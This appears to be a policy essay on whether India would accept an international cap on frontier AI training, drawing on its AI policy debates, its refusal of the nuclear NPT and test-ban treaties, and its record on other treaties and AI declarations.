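India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 6 November 2026 that the country was "very focused" on becoming the world's application capital, Open Magazine reports. He meant turning advances made abroad, as well as those made in India, into products for farming, health care and education.

Economists at India's finance ministry had set out part of the reasoning in January in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the yearly Economic Survey. They observed that AI tools can spread widely while frontier development stays with the few firms that can afford the capital, chips, data and energy. The Mission's spending fits this reasoning fairly well. Even its support for model developers has gone mostly to speech, translation and mid-sized language models.

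Three days after Vaishnaw spoke, Business Standard reported a plan that sounds like the opposite of what he said. Senior officials said the government was likely to push for Indian models and agents in critical sectors under government control, especially defence and aerospace. It could ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. Officials have told the defence sector to look for uses for the Mission's models, and they are asking the developers to expand what those models can do.

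The plan and the slogan are consistent if Indian-controlled models handle the sensitive work and everyone else uses the best models available. A complete ban would be harder to reconcile with the government's other actions. CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, had obtained Mythos only days before, and Anthropic's lab may soon work on government portals. The plan is not yet an order, and CERT-In would be an obvious exception.

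For Sarvam and BharatGen, a protected government market could be worth more than subsidised chips, because it would provide the steady income that Indian consumers do not. But it would also give them less reason to catch up with the frontier, because departments that could buy only Indian models would accept ones that were good enough.

Models of that kind could still exceed a limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft, and Sarvam's next model probably will. India could therefore reject a low limit just to keep building models for its own ministries and languages.

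### The argument among Indians

Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of Infosys, has made the most ambitious proposal. He wants a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, along with ₹2 lakh crore (about $21 billion) in credit guarantees for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips. The yearly sum is 50 times the Mission's current budget and about what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. India could afford that sum, which is roughly 7% of its 2025-26 defence budget.

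Pai's best argument is that a country cannot build clusters and train a frontier team in the weeks after a cut-off, so it has to start while it can still buy chips. Teams also learn mainly by doing large runs, and India will never have experienced people if it always waits for the price to fall. Abhay Karandikar of NITI Aayog takes a similar view of the June order, saying that India was perhaps lagging in AI infrastructure and hardware and would have to become self-reliant, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*. Free Press Journal reports that the government has asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in its AI strategy.

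Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, sounds even more nationalist. He called technology "the ultimate weapon" and declared globalisation dead. Yet he recommends smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones, which cost little and involve no frontier training. Many people who call for sovereign AI are, like Vembu, not calling for India to train a frontier model.

The best-known sceptics are Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS. Both argue that India will gain more from using AI in businesses than from competing to build the largest models, Outlook Business reports. Their companies earn money by installing other firms' technology, so they have a financial interest in this view, as Pai and other investors have in theirs. The sceptics still have the better economic argument, because a model that costs billions loses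 most of its value within a year or two, and a country that did not pay for it can soon download one nearly as good.

Mohapatra's doubts are more practical. He thinks talent and access to compute matter more than capital. That fits with Sarvam using only a small part of its allotted chips for pre-training. If India suddenly had ₹50,000 crore to spend, it would probably buy hardware long before it had enough people to use it well.

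The disagreement is mainly about how long a cut-off might last and what would remain available during it. The sceptics assume that American companies will keep selling their models and Chinese companies will keep giving theirs away. In June, only the most capable American models were cut off, for 18 days, and Chinese models remained available. If India stayed out of a strict agreement between the United States and China, it could lose both supplies and have only the models it had already downloaded.

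## Does India's refusal of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty predict refusal of an AI agreement?

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It then went without most foreign nuclear technology until 2008, when suppliers made an exception to their ban for India even though it still had not signed. A threat to withhold chips and models might therefore fail to bring India into an AI agreement.

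But India's refusal of the NPT is weaker evidence about an AI agreement than it may seem. The NPT would have placed India permanently in the lower of two classes, the countries barred from having nuclear weapons, while China, which had fought a war with India in 1962, stayed free to build more. An AI agreement might not give India a lower status or leave China unrestricted. India has also joined treaties with inspections at least as strict as the NPT's.

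### The cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested in October 1964. India had reactors and a plant for extracting plutonium but no bomb, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

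As a non-nuclear-weapon state, India would have had to give up all nuclear explosives, including any for mining or canal building, and open all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognized nuclear-weapon states had neither duty, and they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament with no deadline. India could not expect to change the definition of a nuclear-weapon state later, because an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

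India had wanted a different bargain. In 1965, it and seven other non-aligned countries proposed principles for a treaty, including a balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the UN General Assembly accepted them (Kumar 2020, in *NPT@50*). Thirty years later, the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said India had intended that countries without nuclear weapons would not seek them, and that countries with them would neither improve them nor build more. He complained that this never happened (quoted in Ghose, *Negotiating the CTBT*).

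### The private advice of 1968

In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi dated 11 April 1968, Ambassador M. A. Husain listed four objections to the treaty that India had made in public (Husain 1968). India had objected that the treaty did nothing about the growth of existing arsenals ("vertical proliferation"), had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and put only the non-nuclear states under inspection. Husain told the prime minister that India's position on existing arsenals was "purely tactical". He wrote that most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states, and that India's argument did not convince many of them.

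Husain also advised against overplaying the threat from China. If China looked like India's real reason for opposing the treaty, the nuclear powers could respond by offering protection, and Indians who wanted a bomb would have a stronger case. Gandhi had been more open a year before, when she linked India's opposition to the danger of atomic blackmail by China, according to N.Z. Press Association's *India Against Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1967.

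On 20 April Gandhi's secretary, P. N. Haksar, drafted instructions for India's delegates at the UN. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) named a hostile China outside the treaty and the unequal inspections as reasons for concern. He told the delegates to vote for any popular amendment on disarmament but to say that it did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict" that no amendment would go far enough.

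Kumar concludes that the government had decided to refuse before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft in March 1968, and that it used the language of disarmament to cover a decision about national interest. The papers support the early date, since Husain wrote of a decision that might "remain firm" despite foreign persuasion. They don't quite support the claim that disarmament was only a cover, because Husain thought it entirely justifiable to press the nuclear powers to disarm and allowed that India might one day have to sign.

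India did not try to block the treaty. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly approved the draft by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 states that abstained. Indira Gandhi told the press that India would not sign, "Aid or no aid", according to The Wire.

Canadian diplomats misjudged India's intentions, although they knew its nuclear programme well and Canada was one of its main nuclear suppliers at the time. An American embassy cable held by the National Security Archive, a document collection in Washington, reports that they had been fairly sure India would sign until about three weeks earlier.

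### One test, then a refusal, then five tests

India exploded its first nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India argued that the explosion was peaceful and so kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation with India.

India did not test again for 24 years and kept calling for a worldwide ban on testing, which it had been the first country to propose, in 1954. When negotiators in Geneva produced a text in 1996, India rejected it.

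India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, explained why on 20 June, in a speech summarised in the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She said the text was shaped more by the "technological preferences" of the nuclear powers than by the needs of disarmament. The five nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, while India had carried out one. Because the treaty banned only explosions, the five could go on improving their weapons with computer simulations and subcritical tests, which stop short of a chain reaction. Ghose said India could accept no restraint on its capability while others refused to give up their weapons and its neighbours continued their programmes.

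She also warned that India would reject any wording that affected its sovereign right to stay out. The final text had that effect, because the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. The United Nations (1996) reported that Ghose told the conference on 20 August that no country had ever lost its right of voluntary consent to a treaty. India blocked the text. A Government of India statement blamed the nuclear powers' wish to keep their "nuclear hegemony". The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to preserve its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996).

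Ledogar was right about India's nuclear option. Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it in September 1996. In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices in three days, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month.

The fullest official defence came from Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister. He argued in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that India could have left its nuclear option unused as long as the world treated nuclear weapons as temporary. But in 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, which in his view permanently legitimised five countries' arsenals. He added that China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme without penalty, and that Africa and southern Asia were the only regions not protected by a nuclear deterrent.

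The essay is less hostile to arms control than its title suggests. Singh offered a voluntary halt to testing and said India would help negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs. He titled his last section "Join the Club".

### Unequal duties, China, politics or prestige?

In *Toward Pokhran II*, Chakma (2005) sorts the usual explanations for why states build nuclear weapons into security, prestige, technological momentum and domestic politics. The debate about India has mostly set security against prestige and domestic politics.

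George Perkovich, an American historian of India's nuclear programme, explains India's pursuit of the bomb mainly by prestige and politics. His 1999 book, *India's Nuclear Bomb*, describes two forces in favour of the bomb, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a review by the former diplomat Thomas Simons in Issues in Science and Technology. Many in the Indian elite wanted to overcome the colonial past, and a small group of government scientists and commentators kept pressing for weapons. The opposing forces were a wish to be morally superior to the nuclear powers, a reluctance to give the army a role, the expense, and fear of the reaction abroad.

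Perkovich's best evidence is the timing of the 1998 tests. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998, and a handful of its leaders ordered the tests soon afterwards, without waiting for the defence review they had promised. They could have finished the review and still tested before the test ban was expected to start in late 1999, which suggests that security was not their main concern. Perkovich (1998), in *Think Again*, quotes a BJP spokesman who had said five years earlier that nuclear weapons would bring India "prestige, power, standing".

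Others give security more weight. *The Making of a Non-Aligned Nuclear Power* (Sarkar, 2015), which draws on Indian, American and French archives, finds that India's fears about its region and its quarrels with Washington were too great for it to sign the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* argues that by 1998 Indian leaders of several parties agreed that nuclear weapons were essential, so another government might well have tested sooner or later. Perkovich's own research gives this some support, since P. V. Narasimha Rao, a prime minister from the rival Congress party, authorised a test in 1995 and then called it off.

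These historians are partly explaining different decisions, since Sarkar's subject is why India would not sign the treaty and Perkovich's strongest material is about why it tested. China's bomb gave every Indian government a reason to keep the nuclear option open, but after 1974 none tested again until 1998. Nearly all Indians resented the treaty's unequal duties, which made refusal easy to defend at home whatever the other motives were. Refusing to sign an AI agreement would also be a separate decision from training a frontier model, and India could refuse without ever training one.

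### What the refusal cost

According to *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2011), a report for the US Congress, the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, in direct response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and stopped its own nuclear exports to India a few years later. India kept its reactors running with its own uranium and occasional foreign fuel, but it never had enough. By 2008 the reactors were producing only about half the power they could.

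Few Indians noticed the harm from refusing the treaty, because nuclear power supplied only about 3% of the country's electricity. Most of the harm fell on one government department, whose leaders would rather bear it than accept inspectors at every nuclear facility.

The sanctions that followed the 1998 tests were broader but shorter. The United States lifted or eased most of its measures within a few months, according to *India and Pakistan* (Rennack, 2002), and President George W. Bush removed the rest on 22 September 2001. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said at the time that the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy except for some defence supplies, the Arms Control Association reported. A finance minister had reason to play down the sanctions, and Simons writes that they did hurt. Still, the economy grew by about 6% in 1998, and no Indian government seriously considered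 reversing course.

### The exception of 2008

In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would open nuclear trade between their countries. That required changes to American law, an inspection agreement with the IAEA and the approval of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members decide by consensus.

India first had to divide its nuclear sites into civilian and military ones. Its March 2006 plan put 14 of a possible 22 power reactors under inspection, eight more than before, according to the Congressional Research Service. India chose which ones, and the other eight stayed closed to inspectors. The U.S. Congress passed a law in December 2006 that let the president waive the usual conditions, and the two governments settled the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007.

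The remaining steps came quickly. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August 2008, and the suppliers met in Vienna in September. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) records the decision and India's commitments to continue its halt to nuclear testing, align its export rules with the group's, give the IAEA wider access to civilian sites, and not transfer technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to countries that lacked it. In return, the members could sell to India's inspected sites. The US House of Representatives approved the American agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, Kerr records, and the inspection agreement entered into force in May 2009.

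India signed all of this without joining the NPT, and it kept its weapons. Manmohan Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, said the decision ended India's "decades long isolation". Critics thought the decision rewarded the wrong behaviour. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, said it broke the NPT's rules and that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that objected.

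The practical gains were mixed. Imported uranium helped raise the reactors' output to about 80% of capacity within a few years. A French company agreed to sell India 300 tonnes of uranium and discussed building up to six reactors. But American suppliers held back because a 2010 Indian law could make them liable for an accident, and by 2025 neither France nor the United States had begun building a reactor in India.

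Indian officials would be unwise to conclude from the nuclear supply ban that a large country can count on waiting until AI suppliers change their minds. The nuclear ban lasted 34 years, and waiting that long for chips would end any hope of reaching the frontier. Washington also made the exception partly because it wanted a strong India to balance China, and it would have less reason to do so again under an agreement it ran jointly with China. The Chinese government went along with the exception in 2008, as the list of participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) confirms, but it has since blocked India's request for full membership in the group.

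### How close is the comparison with AI?

An AI agreement could put the same limits on every country. The MIRI draft would do this for AI training, and its limits would apply to the United States and China too. The NPT never limited nuclear weapons equally, so on this point India would be more likely to sign than it was in 1968. But the MIRI draft would still create two classes of state by giving the United States and China vetoes and using American and Chinese inspectors, whereas the NPT's inspectors come from an international agency. An Indian government would find it very hard to justify letting Chinese officials examine an Indian company's code in Bengaluru.

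The 1996 test-ban treaty may be a closer parallel than the NPT because, like the MIRI draft, it formally set the same rules for every country. The nuclear powers could accept a ban because they had already learned what they needed from testing. The leading AI developers would be in a similar position, since the MIRI draft would let them keep their existing models. Ghose's objection would apply to such a treaty almost unchanged, and it would be stronger the further ahead the leaders were when the treaty took effect.

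An offer to share the benefits of AI without the right to develop it may also remind India of what the NPT offered in 1968. Article V of the treaty promised that nuclear powers would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to others at low cost. Kumar reports that Husain dismissed that kind of offer as an "atomic commercial super-monopoly". Guaranteed access to American models is far more useful than access to nuclear excavation ever was, so India would probably be less scornful now, but it would still object to being dependent.

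China's place in the agreement could push India toward signing or refusing. In 1968 China had the bomb, was outside the treaty, and could have kept adding to its arsenal even if it had joined. An AI agreement that stopped Chinese companies from training larger models would hold back a rival well ahead of India. If India trusted the inspections, its main security argument for refusing would become an argument for signing. If China stayed out, India would have the same reason to refuse as in 1968. Pakistan matters less, because it would depend on Chinese models.

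India would have to import the chips for a frontier cluster, which gives it a reason to sign an AI agreement that it did not have with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1974 it had its own uranium and its own plutonium plant, and a simple bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so suppliers could slow the nuclear programme but not stop it. Refusing an AI agreement would therefore hurt India more and gain it less than refusing the treaty did, unless it had bought the chips beforehand.

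Inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear material, which makes India more likely to refuse. IAEA inspectors measure material at a limited number of sites, and a state can separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, as India did. A single computing cluster can serve both a bank and the navy on the same day, and inspectors need to see code, data and usage records to find out what is being trained on it. If an agreement required very little inspection, India could sign it and give up almost nothing, but other countries would have less assurance that India was complying.

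Private ownership of AI makes refusal less likely. A government department answering directly to the prime minister ran the nuclear programme, so Indian companies lost few customers to the ban on nuclear supplies. Companies own most of India's AI chips, and its IT industry earns $300 billion a year, largely from clients in America and Europe. In 1998 India's software exports were worth less than $3 billion. Companies with that much to lose would lobby hard against a refusal that brought sanctions. AI also has no equivalent of the state scientists who, in Perkovich's account, kept the bomb on the agenda for decades, since the nearest candidate, Sarvam, is a private start-up.

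AI changes faster than nuclear weapons technology, which could push India toward an AI agreement or away from one. A nuclear option keeps its value for decades without being used, which is why India could wait so long between tests. But an unused ability to train large models quickly goes out of date while the leading developers advance, so India has less to protect by staying out. If an agreement halted those developers, the ability would keep its value longer, and India might be more reluctant to give it up.

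Domestic politics also makes an early offer better than a late one. In the concluding chapter of his book, quoted in South Asian Voices, Perkovich argues that getting nuclear weapons changes a democracy's politics so much that removing the original reason for getting them is no longer enough to make it give them up. Scientists, officials and voters become attached to the programme. India has no frontier AI programme, and negotiators would find it easier to secure its agreement before one exists.

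### Treaties India has joined and refused

India's refusal of the NPT is a single, unusual case. India belongs to hundreds of treaties, so a list of only the contested ones exaggerates how often it refuses to join. Even on such a list, India has joined about as many treaties as it has refused.

| Agreement | India's decision | Same duties for all? | Inspection | What India stood to gain | China and Pakistan |
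|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Joined, 1963 | Yes | None | Less fallout, with underground tests still legal | China stayed out; Pakistan signed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Joined, 1974 | Yes | None | A ban on weapons it did not want | Both joined, China in 1984 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Joined, 1992 | No, lighter for poorer countries | Reports | Money and ten extra years | Both joined |
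| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Joined, 1996 | Yes | International, some at short notice | Disarmed neighbours and open chemical trade | Both joined |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Joined, 2016 | Each state sets its own target | Reports and reviews | A claim to finance, with no fixed cap | Both joined |
| Export-control groups for missile, dual-use and chemical technology | Joined, 2016 to 2018 | Yes, among members | None | Easier imports and status | Both outside |
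| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Refused | No | International, for non-nuclear states | Nuclear trade | China joined in 1992; Pakistan refused |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Refused | Yes, on paper | International | Little | China signed but has not ratified; Pakistan refused |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Refused | Yes | Mostly reports | Little | Both outside |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime, 2001 | Refused | Yes | None | Faster access to evidence abroad | Both outside |
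| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Refused | Yes, but it suits exporters | Reports | Little | China joined in 2020; Pakistan outside |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that India can accept a strict agreement. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons. After the convention entered into force in 1997, India admitted to having about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, and by 2009 it had destroyed it all under international inspection. The convention applies the same rules to the United States and China as to India, and it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, which mattered to India's large chemical industry. But giving up mustard gas was fairly easy for India, because the gas was of little military use to a country that could build nuclear weapons.

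India bargained before joining the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals, and India refused to pay for replacing its own. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund for poorer countries, initially $160 million, with another $80 million if India and China joined the treaty, which both did.

Jaswant Singh explained India's treaty choices by saying that it wants agreements that apply to everyone without discrimination. He noted that India was an original party to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. His explanation fits India's refusal of the NPT but not several of its other decisions. India refused the landmine ban, which treats all members alike, and joined the Montreal Protocol because its unequal terms favoured India. For decades India also attacked the export-control groups as cartels that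 denied technology to poorer countries, but it joined three of them once their members were willing to admit it. India seems to object to unequal treaties mainly when their terms put it at a disadvantage.

Whether India's rivals join a treaty explains less about India's own decision than one would expect. India joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 although China had refused, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and India did not. A wish to avoid inspectors does not fully explain India's decisions either, because India accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has refused agreements that have none.

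The rule that best fits the table is that India joins an agreement if the agreement leaves it every means of defence that the government of the day thinks it needs, and if membership brings some benefit. India joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left it free to test underground, but not the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned those tests too. It also stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Its army has used mines on its long land borders, and laid an estimated two million along the Pakistani border during a crisis in 2001 and 2002. India has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty either. When that treaty came to a vote, India was the world's largest arms importer, and it complained that exporters could use the treaty to cancel deliveries without consequence.

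The Budapest Convention is the clearest exception. It would not have taken any weapons from India, and it would have helped Indian police get evidence from foreign companies. India objected that European states and their partners had written it without India, and that one clause lets foreign police obtain some data without asking the government of the country where it is stored. Haksar's own precedent is another exception. In 1951 India refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan, which Haksar called "unequal and discriminatory", although the treaty would not have taken any weapons from India either.

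The rule can also become circular, because anyone can decide after a refusal that India must have needed whatever the treaty banned. Applying it to AI therefore requires judging India's needs in advance. The defence projects that officials have described so far use small models on isolated computers, so a limit on only the largest training runs would take away little that India uses or plans. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much closer to the landmine ban, because it would probably outlaw Sarvam's next model. The objections to the Budapest Convention would apply in full to an agreement that other states wrote and that gave their inspectors access to Indian data.

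### Keeping the rules from outside

India often follows much of a treaty that it has refused to sign. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since May 1998, and it adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules without being a member. It has not joined the treaty banning landmines, but it joined a weaker agreement that restricts their use, and it does not export them. If India refused to join an AI agreement, it would therefore not automatically become a haven for frontier training, since the government could still forbid very large training runs as its own policy.

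India's record on nuclear commitments has some gaps. India used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 test, which fit its own reading of the promise it had made, but few others accepted that reading. Its nuclear officials also explored giving nuclear aid to Libya and Iran during the Cold War. Nor does India's signature on an agreement guarantee full compliance. Kerr notes that India signed an international convention on compensation for nuclear accidents in October 2010, two months after its parliament had passed a liability law that many observers thought inconsistent with it.

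A voluntary limit would also be easy to reverse. India went 24 years without a nuclear test, then resumed testing in 1998 without warning. American intelligence agencies had spotted preparations for a test in 1995 but missed those in 1998, and the US government learned of the explosions from the Indian government's announcement.

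## What do strategic autonomy and India's AI diplomacy suggest?

Indian officials usually defend decisions such as refusing to join the nuclear treaty by citing strategic autonomy, the principle that India should make its own decisions and avoid binding itself to any one power. This principle still leaves some room for an AI agreement. India has signed most of the international texts on AI that it has been offered, though none of them limits what anyone may train. It has been warier of texts about weapons and of compulsory testing.

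### From non-alignment to strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy grew out of non-alignment, the policy of India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who kept the country out of the American and Soviet military blocs. Nehru wanted India to judge each question for itself rather than stay neutral or adopt an ally's disputes.

In 2012 eight Indian policy thinkers restated non-alignment for a world without a Soviet Union in *Nonalignment 2.0*, a report from the Centre for Policy Research in Delhi. One of them was Nandan Nilekani, who now argues against competing to build the largest AI models. They wrote that non-alignment was meant to keep India from defining its interests by goals set elsewhere, and to preserve as much strategic autonomy as possible so that it could pursue its own development. They warned that countries in formal alliances with the United States tended to lose some of that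 autonomy, and thought India and America might do better as friends than as allies.

S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister since 2019, puts less weight on keeping India's distance from the great powers and more on having many partners. In his book *The India Way* (2020), he wrote that India should "engage America, manage China, cultivate Europe, reassure Russia" and bring Japan into play at the same time. He thinks rivalry among the great powers creates opportunities for India.

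### Russian missiles, Russian oil and American technology

India's purchase of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, is the clearest recent case of the country resisting American pressure. It ordered five units in 2018 for about $5.4 billion, even though countries that bought major weapons from Russia risked sanctions under an American law. The United States sanctioned China and Turkey under that law for buying the same system, but never India. Russia had delivered three units by 2023, and the other two were delayed to 2026.

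Resisting pressure over Russian oil cost India more. In August 2025 President Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying the oil, which brought the total to 50%. India called the tariff unfair and kept buying, but its refiners cut their purchases that winter, partly because the US had also sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies. Trump removed the extra tariff in February 2026, and his order recorded an Indian commitment to stop the imports. Indian officials would not confirm the commitment and said energy security came first. A month later, after war disrupted supplies from the Gulf, the US Treasury gave Indian refiners a temporary waiver to buy Russian cargoes already at sea.

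India bought less of the oil when buying became expensive and more when the pressure eased, without ever announcing a change of principle. It might likewise keep to an AI agreement's limits without signing it, as it has with some arms treaties.

India's technology ties with Washington have meanwhile become much closer. Both countries belong to the Quad with Japan and Australia, though its members have no duty to defend one another. India also belongs to Pax Silica. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Pax Silica's partners agreed in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared effort amid competition with China.

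Two months earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had hosted Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Delhi at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China. Jaishankar sees the two events as consistent because each gives India some leverage with the other side.

### Does the doctrine forbid binding agreements?

Strategic autonomy has not stopped India from making binding commitments. In August 1971, four months before a war with Pakistan, India signed a 20-year treaty with the Soviet Union. Each country promised not to help the other's enemies in a war, and to consult the other immediately if either was attacked. Indira Gandhi's government continued to call itself non-aligned, and the Soviet Union affirmed its respect for that policy in the treaty.

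The doctrine does not rule out unequal agreements either. Since 2009 India has let American officials check, at times and places both governments accept, that it uses and guards the weapons it buys from the United States as agreed. India has no similar right to inspect anything in America. In 2018, after more than a decade of argument, it also signed an agreement that gave its forces access to encrypted American communications equipment, but only once the Americans had accepted a version written for India.

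In all three cases India dealt with a single government, helped write the terms and got something its armed forces wanted. It has never promised to go to war automatically for another country. Strategic autonomy may therefore mean, more narrowly, that India avoids commitments whose content other states can decide later. An AI agreement could conflict with that if it let a body lower the training limit after India had joined, and only the United States and China had vetoes in that body.

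Even that reading is an inference from past decisions, and several scholars doubt that the doctrine can predict anything. Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, criticized *Nonalignment 2.0* in 2012, arguing in part that every state wants freedom of action, so wanting it does not settle which partnerships India should choose. The Indian strategist C. Raja Mohan argued in 2020 that the meaning of "strategic autonomy" had changed. In the 1990s, Indians used the term to justify resisting American pressure over Kashmir and nuclear weapons. By 2020, he thought, China was the main threat to India's autonomy, so working with America would protect it.

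History supports those who doubt that strategic autonomy predicts what India will do. Tanvi Madan's *Fateful Triangle* (2020) traces how India moved closer to Washington or Moscow depending on which would help it against China. During the 1962 war, Nehru asked President Kennedy for 12 squadrons of American fighter aircraft. The doctrine has been compatible with asking for American air cover, signing a treaty with Moscow and joining Pax Silica, so an Indian government could use it to defend either accepting or refusing an AI agreement.

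India's decisions about AI are better evidence. The table lists the main ones in order. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Text | India's response | Reason or position India gave |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | AI should be safe and trusted, without holding back innovation |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted against (152 to 4, with 11 abstentions) | An existing arms convention is the right forum |
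| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Safety, innovation and inclusion together |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Abstained (166 to 3, with 15 abstentions) | The same convention should lead |
| Declarations of the military-AI summits, 2023 and 2024 | Did not endorse | No detailed public reason |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Co-chaired and signed | Governance must include access for poorer countries |
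| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Joined the consensus | The UN is the right forum |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI, February 2026 | Hosted and signed | Everyone should share in the benefits |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 | Hosted and signed | Developing countries should help make the rules |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | AI must not create new divides |
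| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Secure supply chains |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

India signed its strongest statement about frontier risk at the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised in the declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose. The countries promised to study the risks together and base their own policies on the results, but did not commit to stop or inspect anything.

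Six months later in Seoul, India signed a ministerial statement that came closer to a limit. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. These thresholds concerned dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the statement set no figure for compute. China attended the summit but did not sign. India was therefore willing to endorse the idea of thresholds without China, at least when companies faced no consequences for crossing them.

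Modi and President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Modi told the other leaders that governance had to manage risks and build trust, but also give everyone access, especially in developing countries. India and China were among 61 signatories of the final statement on safe, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain and the United States refused to sign, so on that occasion India supported more international cooperation than the United States did.

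India then hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It moved the subject further from frontier risk. Safety was one of its seven working themes, which the organisers called chakras. The group on safe and trusted AI aimed for national rules that could work together and for stronger oversight at home that still left room for innovation, according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Other groups dealt with jobs, science, energy use and access to computing.

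The final declaration had more support than any earlier one. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 signatories, including the United States, China, Britain and the European Union, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The signatories could agree partly because the declaration required little of them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary, and the text stresses respect for national sovereignty. The signatories also favoured voluntary, industry-led security measures.

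Several AI companies made separate commitments in Delhi, which were also voluntary. They promised to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. India asked for things that would help it adopt the companies' products, although the heads of the leading companies were there and it could have asked them for limits on dangerous capabilities.

Attracting investment was one of the government's main aims for the summit. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* reports that Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called the summit a "grand success" and said it had brought commitments of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. Because the government was recruiting data-centre builders, it had little reason to propose restrictions on what they could run.

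### Autonomous weapons and military AI

India has been much less willing to support texts on military AI. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. India, Russia, Belarus and Mali were the only countries to vote against the resolution.

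India argued that the resolution would duplicate work already under way in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. India had chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, when the group's members agreed on the first principles for these weapons, including that international humanitarian law applies to them. India considers a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature.

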